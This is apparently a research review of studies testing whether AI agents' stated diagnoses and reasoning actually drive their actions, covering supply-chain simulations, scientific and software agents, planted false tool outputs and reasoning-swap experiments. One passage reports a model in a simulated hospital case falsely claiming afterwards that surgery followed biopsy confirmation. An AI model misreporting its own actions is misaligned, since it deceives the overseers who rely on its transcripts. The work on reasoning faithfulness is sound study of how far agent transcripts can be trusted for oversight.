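The other is delay. Sea freight takes at least three weeks and air freight arrives the following week, so an agent that notices a problem can do almost nothing to add stock that same week, although it can pay to sort a defective batch and recover some units. A stockout may come from an order placed weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose. Knowing how often the reference policy ran out in the same weeks would help show how many of these shortages were avoidable.

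### Freezing orders and overpaying for protection

Deb and Krishnan describe one run in which the agent ordered too little. On seed 1, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. In week 16, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed long waits at the port and skipped its sea order. By week 22, it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover and ordered nothing, writing that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". Those units were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. It had no stock at the end of each week from 21 to 24, and those weeks cost $660 to $823 each.

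In week 22 the agent reasoned as if the trapped goods were available, but its decision not to order by sea may have been right. A new sea order could not have arrived before week 25, when the trapped goods landed anyway and only two weeks of sales remained. Earlier orders or too little air freight better explain the empty shelves. This run also wasn't typical of Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest average skill of the four models on persistent seeds, at 0.70.

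DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake on seed 25, where the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, it wrote that the disruption was "confirmed", fixed its freight rate for four weeks and ordered 40 units by the longer route around the Cape of Good Hope. Within two weeks it had also flown in extra units and built up 80 units of new orders, on top of 117 already in transit. In week 6 it correctly noted that the canal was reopening, but it had already committed the money. Its skill score was −1.45.

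Deb and Krishnan find no detection error in either run. But in week 4, a fall in canal traffic justified a probability of only about 0.71, and the prompt had warned the agent that the first week is ambiguous. "Confirmed" was therefore overconfident, although it counts as a correct diagnosis. Some of the overpaying may have happened because the agent, though right about the factor, was too certain of it.

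Overpaying also explains Claude Sonnet 5's worst results. In each of its nine runs below the floor, it spent more on air freight than its entire extra cost compared with the floor. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly overspending on real problems.

GPT-5.4 often named a problem but did not use the matching remedy. In 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, it never paid for an inspection. Inspection is often not worth the fee, though, so skipping it does not necessarily show that the model ignored its diagnosis. At the worst defect rate, 6%, a batch of 30 units contains about 1.8 defective ones. Inspection recovers about 70% of these and saves at most $35 for each, $15 in rework and $20 for a lost sale. The total saving is at most about $44, barely more than the $40 fee, and inspecting smaller batches would lose money.

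### Ignoring a belief and planning badly from it

An agent ignores its diagnosis if it would still have placed the same order after writing a different diagnosis. It plans badly if the order depends on the diagnosis but is a poor way to deal with the problem. Okcu and colleagues separate a belief from the mechanism that turns it into an action, which allows for both failures. Either can produce a high cost, but a supervisor can predict the mistake from the transcript only if the order depends on the diagnosis, as when an agent stops ordering whenever it writes that the port is congested.

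The two runs above look more like bad planning. Claude Sonnet 5 skipped a sea order when it noticed the congestion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the Cape route when it noticed the closure. Still, the port and canal readings could have produced both the rationale and the order without the rationale influencing the order, and Deb and Krishnan did not test this by editing the rationales.

The agent submits the rationale with the sea order, after that week's air shipments and freight locks, so the rationale can't have caused them. Agents sometimes misreport the order of events afterwards. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital case in which GPT-5.6 Terra carried out cancer surgery before reading the biopsy report. The model later wrote that the surgery had followed confirmation by biopsy.

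### Diagnosis and action in other long tasks

A few other benchmarks from 2026 grade both what an agent says about a problem and what it does. In Clark, Su and colleagues' *SREGym* (2026), agents face 90 faults in live computer systems. They submit a written diagnosis and then attempt a repair. Repairs succeeded 68 to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22 to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent and condition.

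Correct diagnoses are clearly associated with better repairs, but part of the difference may arise because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Agents can also revise their hypotheses after submitting a diagnosis. One agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, so a successful repair after a wrong diagnosis may come from a better hypothesis the agent formed later.

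An agent may also run out of time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) subjected live systems to about sixty overlapping faults per run. Some agents located many of the causes but almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and the agents worked in turns of at most 110 seconds.

In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *CausalGame* (2026), successful agents often lack a correct explanation for their success. Agents design drones, test them in small batches, and submit a final design with a written explanation. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna helps enemies find the drone, so protecting the antenna too well makes the drone less likely to survive. Only 5 to 7% of all sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, and even agents with successful designs usually failed to identify the mechanism.

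In 9.7% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a much stronger one. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent saw 70% of its drones survive with an antenna setting of 5 but still submitted a setting of 10. An agent can try a good setting without concluding that the antenna was the reason it worked, so these sessions don't necessarily show agents acting against what they knew.

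## Whether agents revise what they say, and whether their behaviour changes with it

An agent with a wrong hypothesis has to notice that the evidence contradicts it and then act differently. Researchers study this either by labelling the steps in transcripts of ordinary runs or by planting a false observation and seeing what the agent does next. The labelled transcripts contain few written revisions. But after a planted falsehood, agents often reach the right answer without writing that something was wrong, so an agent may have learned something even if its transcript contains no written revision.

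### Labelling the steps of scientific agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks were workflows with a known solution path, such as simulating a material. Others required hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in an unknown solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

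The findings about revision come from a much smaller set of 626 transcripts, all from agents that wrote reasoning before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the transcripts, including some of its own. It first read overlapping windows of 20 messages and marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence (any tool result), judgement (an interpretation of a result) and commitment (an answer the agent sticks to without enough support). It then drew arrows between these items, such as one from a hypothesis to the test that examines it. The paper lists "update" as another kind of item, but in the labelling instructions an update is an arrow from an old hypothesis to its replacement.

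The resulting graphs define the failures. A result counts as ignored if no arrow leads from it to a later judgement or hypothesis. Beliefs count as never updated if no arrow in the whole transcript links a hypothesis to a revised one. By these definitions, agents ignored evidence in 68% of transcripts and never updated a belief in 71%. Evidence against a hypothesis led to a revision in 26%. The models differed a good deal:

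| Share of transcripts with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No revised hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A revision prompted by evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unrepaired | 23% | 24% | 8% |

A passage in the paper's appendix gives very different rates, including evidence-led revision in only 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts and 1% of GPT-4o's. These figures conflict with the detailed table in the same appendix and may be left over from an earlier round of labelling.

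### What the percentages count

These figures are all shares of transcripts. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* correctly describes the 68% as the tasks in which agents ignored evidence "at least once". An agent could make 20 to 40 model calls per task, and a single unused result was enough for the task to count. Ignored evidence was also most common in workflow tasks (82%, against 60% in tasks that required hypotheses). Many results in workflow tasks presumably just confirm that a step worked.

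Likewise, the 26% doesn't mean that agents changed their minds after 26% of refutations, because some had the right hypothesis from the start and others never saw anything that contradicted theirs. For two of the three models, more transcripts contain a revision prompted by evidence than contain an unrepaired contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in 43% of its transcripts, and evidence prompted a revision in 41% of all its transcripts. So these agents seldom wrote down a change of mind, but when they did, it was usually in response to a result.

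Three experts checked the labels in 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of them. They seem to have marked each of the model's labels as correct or incorrect, which would catch a wrong arrow more easily than a missing one. But missing arrows are what cause evidence to be counted as ignored and beliefs as fixed. The model was also instructed to label only what was stated in the text and to leave out anything uncertain, so the graphs can't show a revision that an agent makes without stating it.

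One of the paper's examples of a fixed belief may include a revision. While setting up a simulation of silicon, GPT-4o mistook the folder `/potentials/SW` for a file, which caused an error. Ríos-García and colleagues write that this belief persisted unmodified through the rest of the run. But a later version of the agent's script pointed to `/potentials/SW/Si.sw`, a file inside that folder. The agent had stopped acting on its mistake, although the graph shows no update.

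In other examples, an agent revises its stated hypothesis without changing its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester, reasoning that simulations are approximate. It had withdrawn its revision before answering, so its answer agreed with the last view it stated.

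In another run, the same model obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules, including the correct one, all with 18 carbon atoms. It wrote that it was looking back at the list, then tested a compound with 16 carbon atoms, which can't have been on the list. Someone reading only the reasoning would think the agent had used the list.

Ríos-García and colleagues also started new runs from partial transcripts of old ones. On the ion and spectrum tasks, agents that inherited all but the last step or two of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. Errors are evidently hard to undo that late in a run. But the agents inherited the earlier actions and results as well as the written hypotheses, so this doesn't show that the hypotheses caused the failures. In the ion task, the earlier actions may also have used up part of the limited sample.

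### Software agents, step by step

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) hand-labelled transcripts of 40 runs from each of three agents that fix bugs in code. They counted individual steps, 2,822 in total. Each step has a thought, an action and a result, and the labels describe how each part relates to what comes next.

| Share of labelled pairs | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
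|---|---|---|---|
| Action does not fit the thought before it | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Thought contradicts the previous thought | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Result has no influence on the next thought | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 5.6% | 5.1% | 25.8% |

These rates are compatible with the much higher ones for the scientific agents. RepairAgent's runs averaged 34 steps, so a typical run had 33 results that could influence a later thought. If the agent had an independent 3.4% chance of ignoring each result, about 68% of runs (1 − 0.966³³) would include at least one ignored result. An agent can therefore use nearly every result and still ignore evidence in most of its runs.

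Actions that didn't match the agent's thought were more common in failed runs. Of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, 12 contained at least one mismatch, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. Failed runs were nearly twice as long, which gave more chances for a mismatch, but the rate per step was also higher (1.4% against 0.8%). In one case, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. It then continued to step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

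A contradiction between two thoughts is harder to interpret, because it may be a sensible revision. Bouzenia and Pradel illustrate the label with an agent that suspects function A and then rightly places the error in function B, as the stack trace (a record of which functions were running) shows. In a much worse, real case, RepairAgent wrote that its fix had passed all the tests and, one step later, that its previous fixes hadn't worked. Outright reversals of either kind were rare from one thought to the next, but the researchers did not label links between steps further apart, so they could have missed slower revisions.

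AutoCodeRover's results failed to influence its next action about four times as often as they failed to influence its next thought. So in roughly a fifth of its steps, a result influenced the agent's next thought but not its next action. This resembles a written revision without a change in behaviour, but AutoCodeRover follows a set routine of searching, locating and fixing, which may have dictated many of those actions.

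### Planting a wrong tool output

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, describes an experiment in which researchers chose when the evidence would contradict the agent, which they can't do with ordinary transcripts. They began with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each run they replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with genuine tools. They used three models and six kinds of replacement, for 3,175 altered runs.

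The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of scored runs. In 54.8% of scored runs, or about 63% of those with correct answers, they did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 reached the correct answer 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 71 to 78%. Agents often noticed when an output was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and false.

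In most of these recoveries, the agent appears to have revised its idea without saying so. If scientific agents leave their revisions unstated as often, a count of written updates would miss more than half of them. The 71% of scientific transcripts with no update would then include cases where the agent kept a wrong idea, changed course without saying so, or had nothing to revise.

A silent recovery may not involve any revision, though, because the agent may never have believed the false output. Every run began with a question that the model had already answered correctly. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists HotpotQA among the benchmarks where models can rely heavily on knowledge from their training. An agent that knows the answer can disregard a false passage and answer correctly without changing its text or behaviour,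 and it has no reason to change either.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the agent for an answer just before and just after it reads the false output. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was correct before the tool call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). If the HotpotQA agents resisted false outputs as often, most of their silent recoveries involved no change of mind, but the tasks and models are too different to be confident of this.

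The *ToolGate* result also shows that revising is not always an improvement. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly concludes from its experiments that responding to tools can correct a model's weak beliefs but can also replace strong, correct ones.

Recovery is much harder in tasks that can't be finished from memory. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents worked through multi-step workflows in which tools failed without reporting an error. Their instructions already told them to inspect unexpected outputs, but they completed only 35 of 320 runs (10.9%). When an automatic detector added a warning to the tool's result, they completed 90 (28.1%). Most runs still failed, even though the agents nearly always responded to the warnings. After a warning, they switched to a suggested substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time, retried 14.0% of the time and made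 no further tool call 3.9% of the time.

### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

Sometimes an agent changes neither what it says nor what it does when it should change both. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one example, an agent looking for a knife goes to a table, and the game lists a knife among the objects there. The agent writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search a drawer, so its action matches its stated belief even though that belief is out of date.

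Such lapses occurred in 7 to 10% of successful runs. They occurred in 20% of failed runs for an agent with no task-specific training, 77% for one trained to imitate good runs, and 70% for one trained by reinforcement learning.

An agent that writes "I still need to find a knife" might have registered the knife all the same. To check, the researchers appended a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether a key is in a box, and compared the scores that the model gave to the two answers:

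belief = *y* × [(score for yes − score for no) − (the same difference with an empty history)]

Here *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive value means that the agent leans towards the truth. The subtraction removes any tendency to answer that question one way regardless of what has happened. (This method reads the model's answer to a question, not its activations.)

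Wang and colleagues asked these questions at three points in each of 100 cases where the agent had overlooked an observation in its reasoning. Before the action that produced the observation, the value was near zero. After the action but before its result, the value was clearly negative, so the agent expected the wrong thing. Once the agent had seen the result, the value rose a little but stayed negative, which Wang and colleagues call belief inertia.

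The values come from selected cases in which the agent's reasoning had already gone wrong, so they can't show how common belief inertia is. In these cases, the agents also leaned towards the outdated answer when asked directly, which makes silent revision an unlikely explanation. Transcript labels alone can't distinguish belief inertia from silent revision.

When the researchers added a description of the true situation to the history, the values turned positive and success rates rose, so the agents could apparently act on the information once it was stated explicitly. But the description may have influenced the action directly as well as through the belief, and it may have contained more information than the observation the agents had overlooked. Success rates also rose when the agent had to write an expectation, a check and an updated belief at every step.

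### Lessons that agents write for later runs

Some agents keep a memory between tasks, which may include raw records of successful runs and short lessons that a model draws from past successes and failures. A lesson is a kind of written revision, because it states what to do differently next time. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents' later behaviour depends on these lessons.

Researchers altered the memories of four agent systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with meaningless symbols or with remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles."

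Altering the raw records usually lowered success rates substantially, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. One system, ReasoningBank, stores lessons but no raw records. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing their content with symbols did little harm and occasionally helped slightly. Having some text in that part of the prompt apparently mattered more than its content.

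This is the clearest case of agents writing a revision that their later behaviour doesn't follow. But raw records change behaviour even without a written lesson. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3-32B. The lessons had little influence throughout the model, while the history of the current run had the most influence in the model's later layers.

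The test has some weaknesses. The researchers compared success rates, which don't show whether an agent took a different route and still succeeded. None of the replacement lessons recommended a different action, which would have been a stronger test of whether the lesson caused the behaviour. The garbled version they print still contains most of the original advice. That advice is also fairly obvious (when search results are ambiguous, look up the exact name), so the agent might have done the same without it.

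Agents do sometimes follow lessons, and perform worse as a result. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In 62% to 79% of these failures for Qwen3-32B, the agent drifted from the user's request towards something a lesson suggested. Notes about a task in progress can also mislead an agent if they go out of date, as in an experiment with file locks.

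### People who think aloud

People don't always say when they change their minds either. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 games. An on-screen message reminded them to speak after about ten seconds of silence. The researchers compared the 144 recordings, all of completed games, with 119 successful runs by language models that had extra software for memory and planning.

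The people accepted 15 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 11 of them (73%). The models accepted 593 and corrected 451 (76%). One player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but then found that clicking the shape's white end was enough and took back the earlier explanation. In such cases, behaviour changes along with the stated explanation.

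These rates are far higher than the 26% for scientific agents, but they are shares of wrong conclusions, whereas the 26% is a share of transcripts. They also come only from games that the player finished, and a player who never corrects a serious mistake is less likely to finish. The models were also newer, and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap between 15 and 593 also doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes. Models write out rules in explicit detail, which makes their errors easy to find. People more often describe a rule loosely or just admit confusion. They said they didn't understand a rule 79 times, compared with 29 times for the models.

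Four of the people's wrong conclusions and 142 of the models' have no recorded correction, yet the player succeeded in all of those games. Some of the rules may not have mattered much. In other cases, the player may have started acting on the right rule without mentioning it.

GPT-6 Astra's runs show how little the visible text can reveal about learning. With the Standard software, the agent finished 12 of the 25 games, and the record shows that it recognised 77.5% of the rules it could have observed. It later drifted from 55 of 221 rules that it had recognised. With the Provider Adapter, it finished all 25 games, but the record shows that it recognised only 41.2% of the rules. It must have learned more than that to finish. It may have written the missing rules in the reasoning that the Provider Adapter hides from outsiders, so this isn't necessarily silent revision, but no one could tell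 from the public record alone.

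## Replacing the agent's reasoning before it acts

Researchers test whether an agent's reasoning causes its actions by altering the reasoning before the agent acts and checking whether its actions change. In the most detailed such study, agents given reasoning written for a slightly different situation nearly always took the action that reasoning led to, even when their own history contradicted it. In other experiments, contradicting a step of the reasoning often changed nothing. Much of the difference depends on whether the alteration changes the agent's stated conclusion and whether the model could have made the decision without the written reasoning.

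### How the intervention works

The method comes from work on question answering. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, altered what it had written, and then asked for its answer. They illustrate the alterations with the calculation 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120:

- **Truncation:** keep only the first line and ask for the answer at once.
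- **Inserted error:** change 120 to 100 and let the model write the rest from there.
- **Filler:** replace all of the reasoning with rows of dots, which leave the model room to compute but say nothing.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the text but keep its meaning, in case the exact wording carries information that a reader can't see.

Later studies also swap in reasoning from another situation. With an agent, the researcher checks the next command or movement instead of an answer. Truncating the reasoning or replacing it with filler tests whether the agent needs the text at all. Inserting an error or swapping the reasoning is closer to comparing *h* with *h′*, because the new text points to a different action.

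Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without reasoning, the model could already answer 82 to 96% of the science questions, but only 28% of the algebra problems. The model's answers sometimes depended on the reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the truncation test showed more dependence than on any other task except algebra. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrases worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit came from the reasoning's content.

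Researchers score the filler test in different ways. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the reasoning with a single ellipsis, arguing that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. It counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

### The file-lock task

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) ran tests of this kind on agents. The agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message gives the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it was, but not whether the file is now locked. If beta.log started unlocked and the job has flipped its lock once, it is now locked.

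The full history of messages and commands stays in the prompt, so a simple program can always work out the current locks. The agent can also spend one of its eight turns checking a file. Its main score is the violation rate:

violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file / all attempts to move or delete a file

Files count only if the agent has not yet archived them. If two of an agent's ten attempts are on locked files, its violation rate is 20%.

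The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 8 and 9 billion parameters and come from the same developer. Both can issue a command with or without reasoning first, so the researchers could switch reasoning off without changing the model.

### Writing reasoning and keeping it

Reasoning could help because the agent writes it just before acting, or because the agent can reread what it wrote on earlier turns. Mouseli and Moayedi varied the two separately:

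| | Violation rate, Qwen3-8B | Violation rate, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning on every turn, earlier reasoning deleted | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning on every turn, earlier reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Writing reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The agent completed 76% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so it did not lower its violation rate by avoiding the task.

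Kept reasoning was more useful in some other conditions. In sixteen-turn episodes, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. In eight-turn episodes, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate from 53% to 65%. It also reduced violations by agents that did not reason on the current turn, though partly because they moved fewer files.

Many of the violations that reasoning prevented involved files that the agent had already been told were locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 112 times on log files. In 106 of those cases, the agent's most recent explicit information was that the file was locked, and no later event had changed that. When the researchers asked the model directly about such files, it answered almost perfectly even without reasoning. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, except that the agent had not written the belief down before acting. Reasoning seems to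 help the agent apply facts it already has, as well as work out new ones.

### Notes that go out of date

An agent's notes can be correct when it writes them and wrong a few turns later. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi collected 150 situations in which the agent's last note about a file's lock was correct, for example "beta.log is unlocked". They then created two versions of the next message, one with an announcement that the file's lock had flipped and one without it.

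*Update sensitivity* measures how much the announcement changes the agent's behaviour in the right direction. The agent should move the file less often after a flip that locks it and more often after a flip that unlocks it. With its notes but no current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 of 75 cases before a locking flip and in 31 after it. For unlocking flips, the count rose from 3 to 9. The total change in the right direction was 5 + 6 = 11 out of 150, a sensitivity of 0.07. When the agent also reasoned on the current turn, the count fell from 52 to 21 for locking flips and rose from 0 to 19 for unlocking flips. The total change was then 31 + 19 = 50 out of 150, a sensitivity of 0.33.

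An outdated note can be worse than no note. After a flip had locked the file, Qwen3-8B without current reasoning moved the file in 10 of 75 cases when the researchers had deleted its notes, and in 31 when it could still read them.

Even with current reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 cases. Each time, its reasoning had concluded that the file was unlocked, so it acted on its stated hypothesis, which was wrong. All 21 files had also changed status earlier in the episode, so the agent may have confused the two announcements. When the researchers labelled each announcement as a separate event, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a new run of the experiment.

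Qwen3.5-9B's sensitivity rose similarly, from 0.11 to 0.31. After a locking flip, it often checked the file first (36 of 75 cases), so it had less to gain from the labels.

Asking the agent what it believes would not have solved the problem. When Qwen3-8B answered questions about flipped locks without reasoning, it tended to give the outdated value. Mouseli and Moayedi then copied activations between histories that differed in one lock. The model's answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while its command depended more on activations at the rest of the history. An agent's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file can therefore come from different computations.

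### Filler, a correct table and swapped reasoning

In the next experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved situations per model and varied only the text in front of the command. These were the violations, out of all attempts to move or delete a file:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as long as the agent's own reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
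| Reasoning from an unrelated episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of every lock | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The results with dots rule out extra length alone as the explanation for the benefit. More surprisingly, the agent had everything it needed to know in the table and still moved files listed there as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. A smaller share of its attempts broke the rule, but the total number of violations rose. The agent did better with its own reasoning, presumably because it also used that reasoning to work out which command to issue.

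Swapping the model's reasoning between two histories is the most direct test of whether its actions depend on that reasoning. The researchers made two copies of a history and changed one word, so that a log file started out locked in one copy and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in the history mentioned the lock. The model wrote reasoning for each copy, and the researchers then swapped the two texts.

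With the reasoning for the unlocked copy, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, which it had never done with its own reasoning. When the file was unlocked, the reasoning for the unlocked copy led the agent to move it in 45 pairs, and in most of the others it led to some other command. The agent therefore followed the supplied text almost completely, even though its own history showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B, given the reasoning for the unlocked copy, moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs whether its history showed the file as locked or unlocked. Okcu and colleagues found a weaker effect in their grid world, where the agent's preferred move followed transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched cases near the end of the text.

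Qwen3-8B also followed the supplied reasoning when the lock had flipped once and the agent had to work out the lock's current state. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs when its reasoning was swapped, compared with 4 when it used its own.

In these harder cases, the swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 7 of 303 pairs before the swap and 12 after. But with its own reasoning, the model moved the file in only 12 pairs even when the file was unlocked. Because the two texts led to nearly the same behaviour, swapping them could not show much about whether the agent followed them.

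### Changing the stated belief but not the plan

A swap replaces everything in the reasoning, including the stated hypothesis ("beta.log is locked") and the plan that follows from it ("so I should leave it and archive gamma.log"). To separate their effects, Mouseli and Moayedi took the model's own finished reasoning and changed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. As a control, they put the same words in capital letters without changing their meaning.

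In all but one pair, the edit did not change whether the agent moved the file. When the agent had originally written that the file was locked, no edit led either model to move it. When the agent had written that the file was unlocked and the edit changed this to "locked", Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 41 pairs, compared with 42 before the edit.

A natural interpretation is that the agent acts on its plan, and the hypothesis matters only while the agent is forming that plan. In one edited example, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still said not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. This fits the poker study, where agents nearly always made the move they had announced but did not always announce the move their calculation implied. The agent's retained notes also support this interpretation. Sentences that combined a lock statement with words such as "move" or "check"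 prevented more violations than plain lock statements, although the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

The hypothesis may still affect what the agent does, though. The edit made Qwen3-8B more likely to move a locked file, raising the log-probability of the move command by 28% as much as the full swap did, but not enough to make it the agent's first choice. The edit also missed some statements, such as "it's unlocked" and sentences about several files at once, so the old hypothesis often remained elsewhere in the text.

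The comparison is also uneven because after a swap, all of the reasoning supports one state of the lock and only the history contradicts it. The edit changes only a few words about the lock, so the plan and the history both still support the original state. Editing only the plan and leaving the lock statements intact would make a better comparison.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the hypothesis shaped the plan, because the agent had already written the plan when the researchers made the edit. To test that, they would have to change the first statement about the lock, let the agent write the rest of its reasoning, and then read its command. Mouseli and Moayedi did not do this in the file-lock task, but others have used the same procedure with questions.

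### Contradicting one step and letting the model continue

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o agent answer questions, replaced its first reasoning step with a contradictory one, and had it rewrite everything after that step. Another model judged how similar the new answer was to the old one. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the answer stayed essentially the same despite a strong contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave practically the same answer as before.

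Khanzadeh calls such reasoning theatre, but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. The later reasoning may have determined the answer in those cases, so a high violation rate shows only that the planted step failed to change the outcome. The sample is also unclear. The paper mentions both 500 queries and an audit of 30 traces, but the percentages for the three categories can't all come from 30 traces.

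Jia and Mu (2026) use a similar procedure in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, but they distinguish how the model responds to the altered step. They started from questions that the model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model may ignore the error without comment, as many agents did with false tool outputs, or it may correct the error explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer.

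Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Its unaided accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. On one especially hard kind of arithmetic, it followed 64.5% of numerical errors. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern at higher rates.

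Two people checked a sample of the labels and judged that many answers marked wrong on the reasoning tasks, the hardest ones, had been scored incorrectly. In a random sample, they found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases on those tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three test sets stayed the same. This problem doesn't affect the comparison among 29 subjects within the knowledge test, where the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

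DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, also followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for it, at 16.8% on the reasoning tasks and 2.7% on the knowledge test. Both rates were well below Gemma's, although the model was less accurate than Gemma in both cases. Training therefore matters as well as difficulty, and rates from small models without reasoning training may not apply to the agents people use now.

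### Robots that write before they move

Some robots also write reasoning before they act. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction, writes reasoning, then outputs ten small arm movements before reasoning again. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning, or both. In one simulated run, the instruction was to turn on a stove but the altered reasoning named a cream cheese box, and the robot picked up the box.

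The ten tasks in the main experiment share one scene, so the image alone doesn't tell the robot which task to do. Success rates fell by these amounts from those in unaltered runs:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 20.8 |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 38.0 |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 85.8 |

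When the instruction was wrong, giving the robot the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 lost points. The robot's movements therefore depend on the content of its reasoning, but also directly on the instruction. Naming the wrong object only in the instruction reduced performance more than naming it only in the reasoning. Doing both reduced performance by more than the sum of the separate effects, so either text can partly make up for an error in the other. Trinh and colleagues cite earlier work on another robot model, GraspVLA. When its reasoning and instruction specified different tasks, it completed the task in its reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never the one in its instruction. Robot models evidently differ in how they resolve such conflicts.

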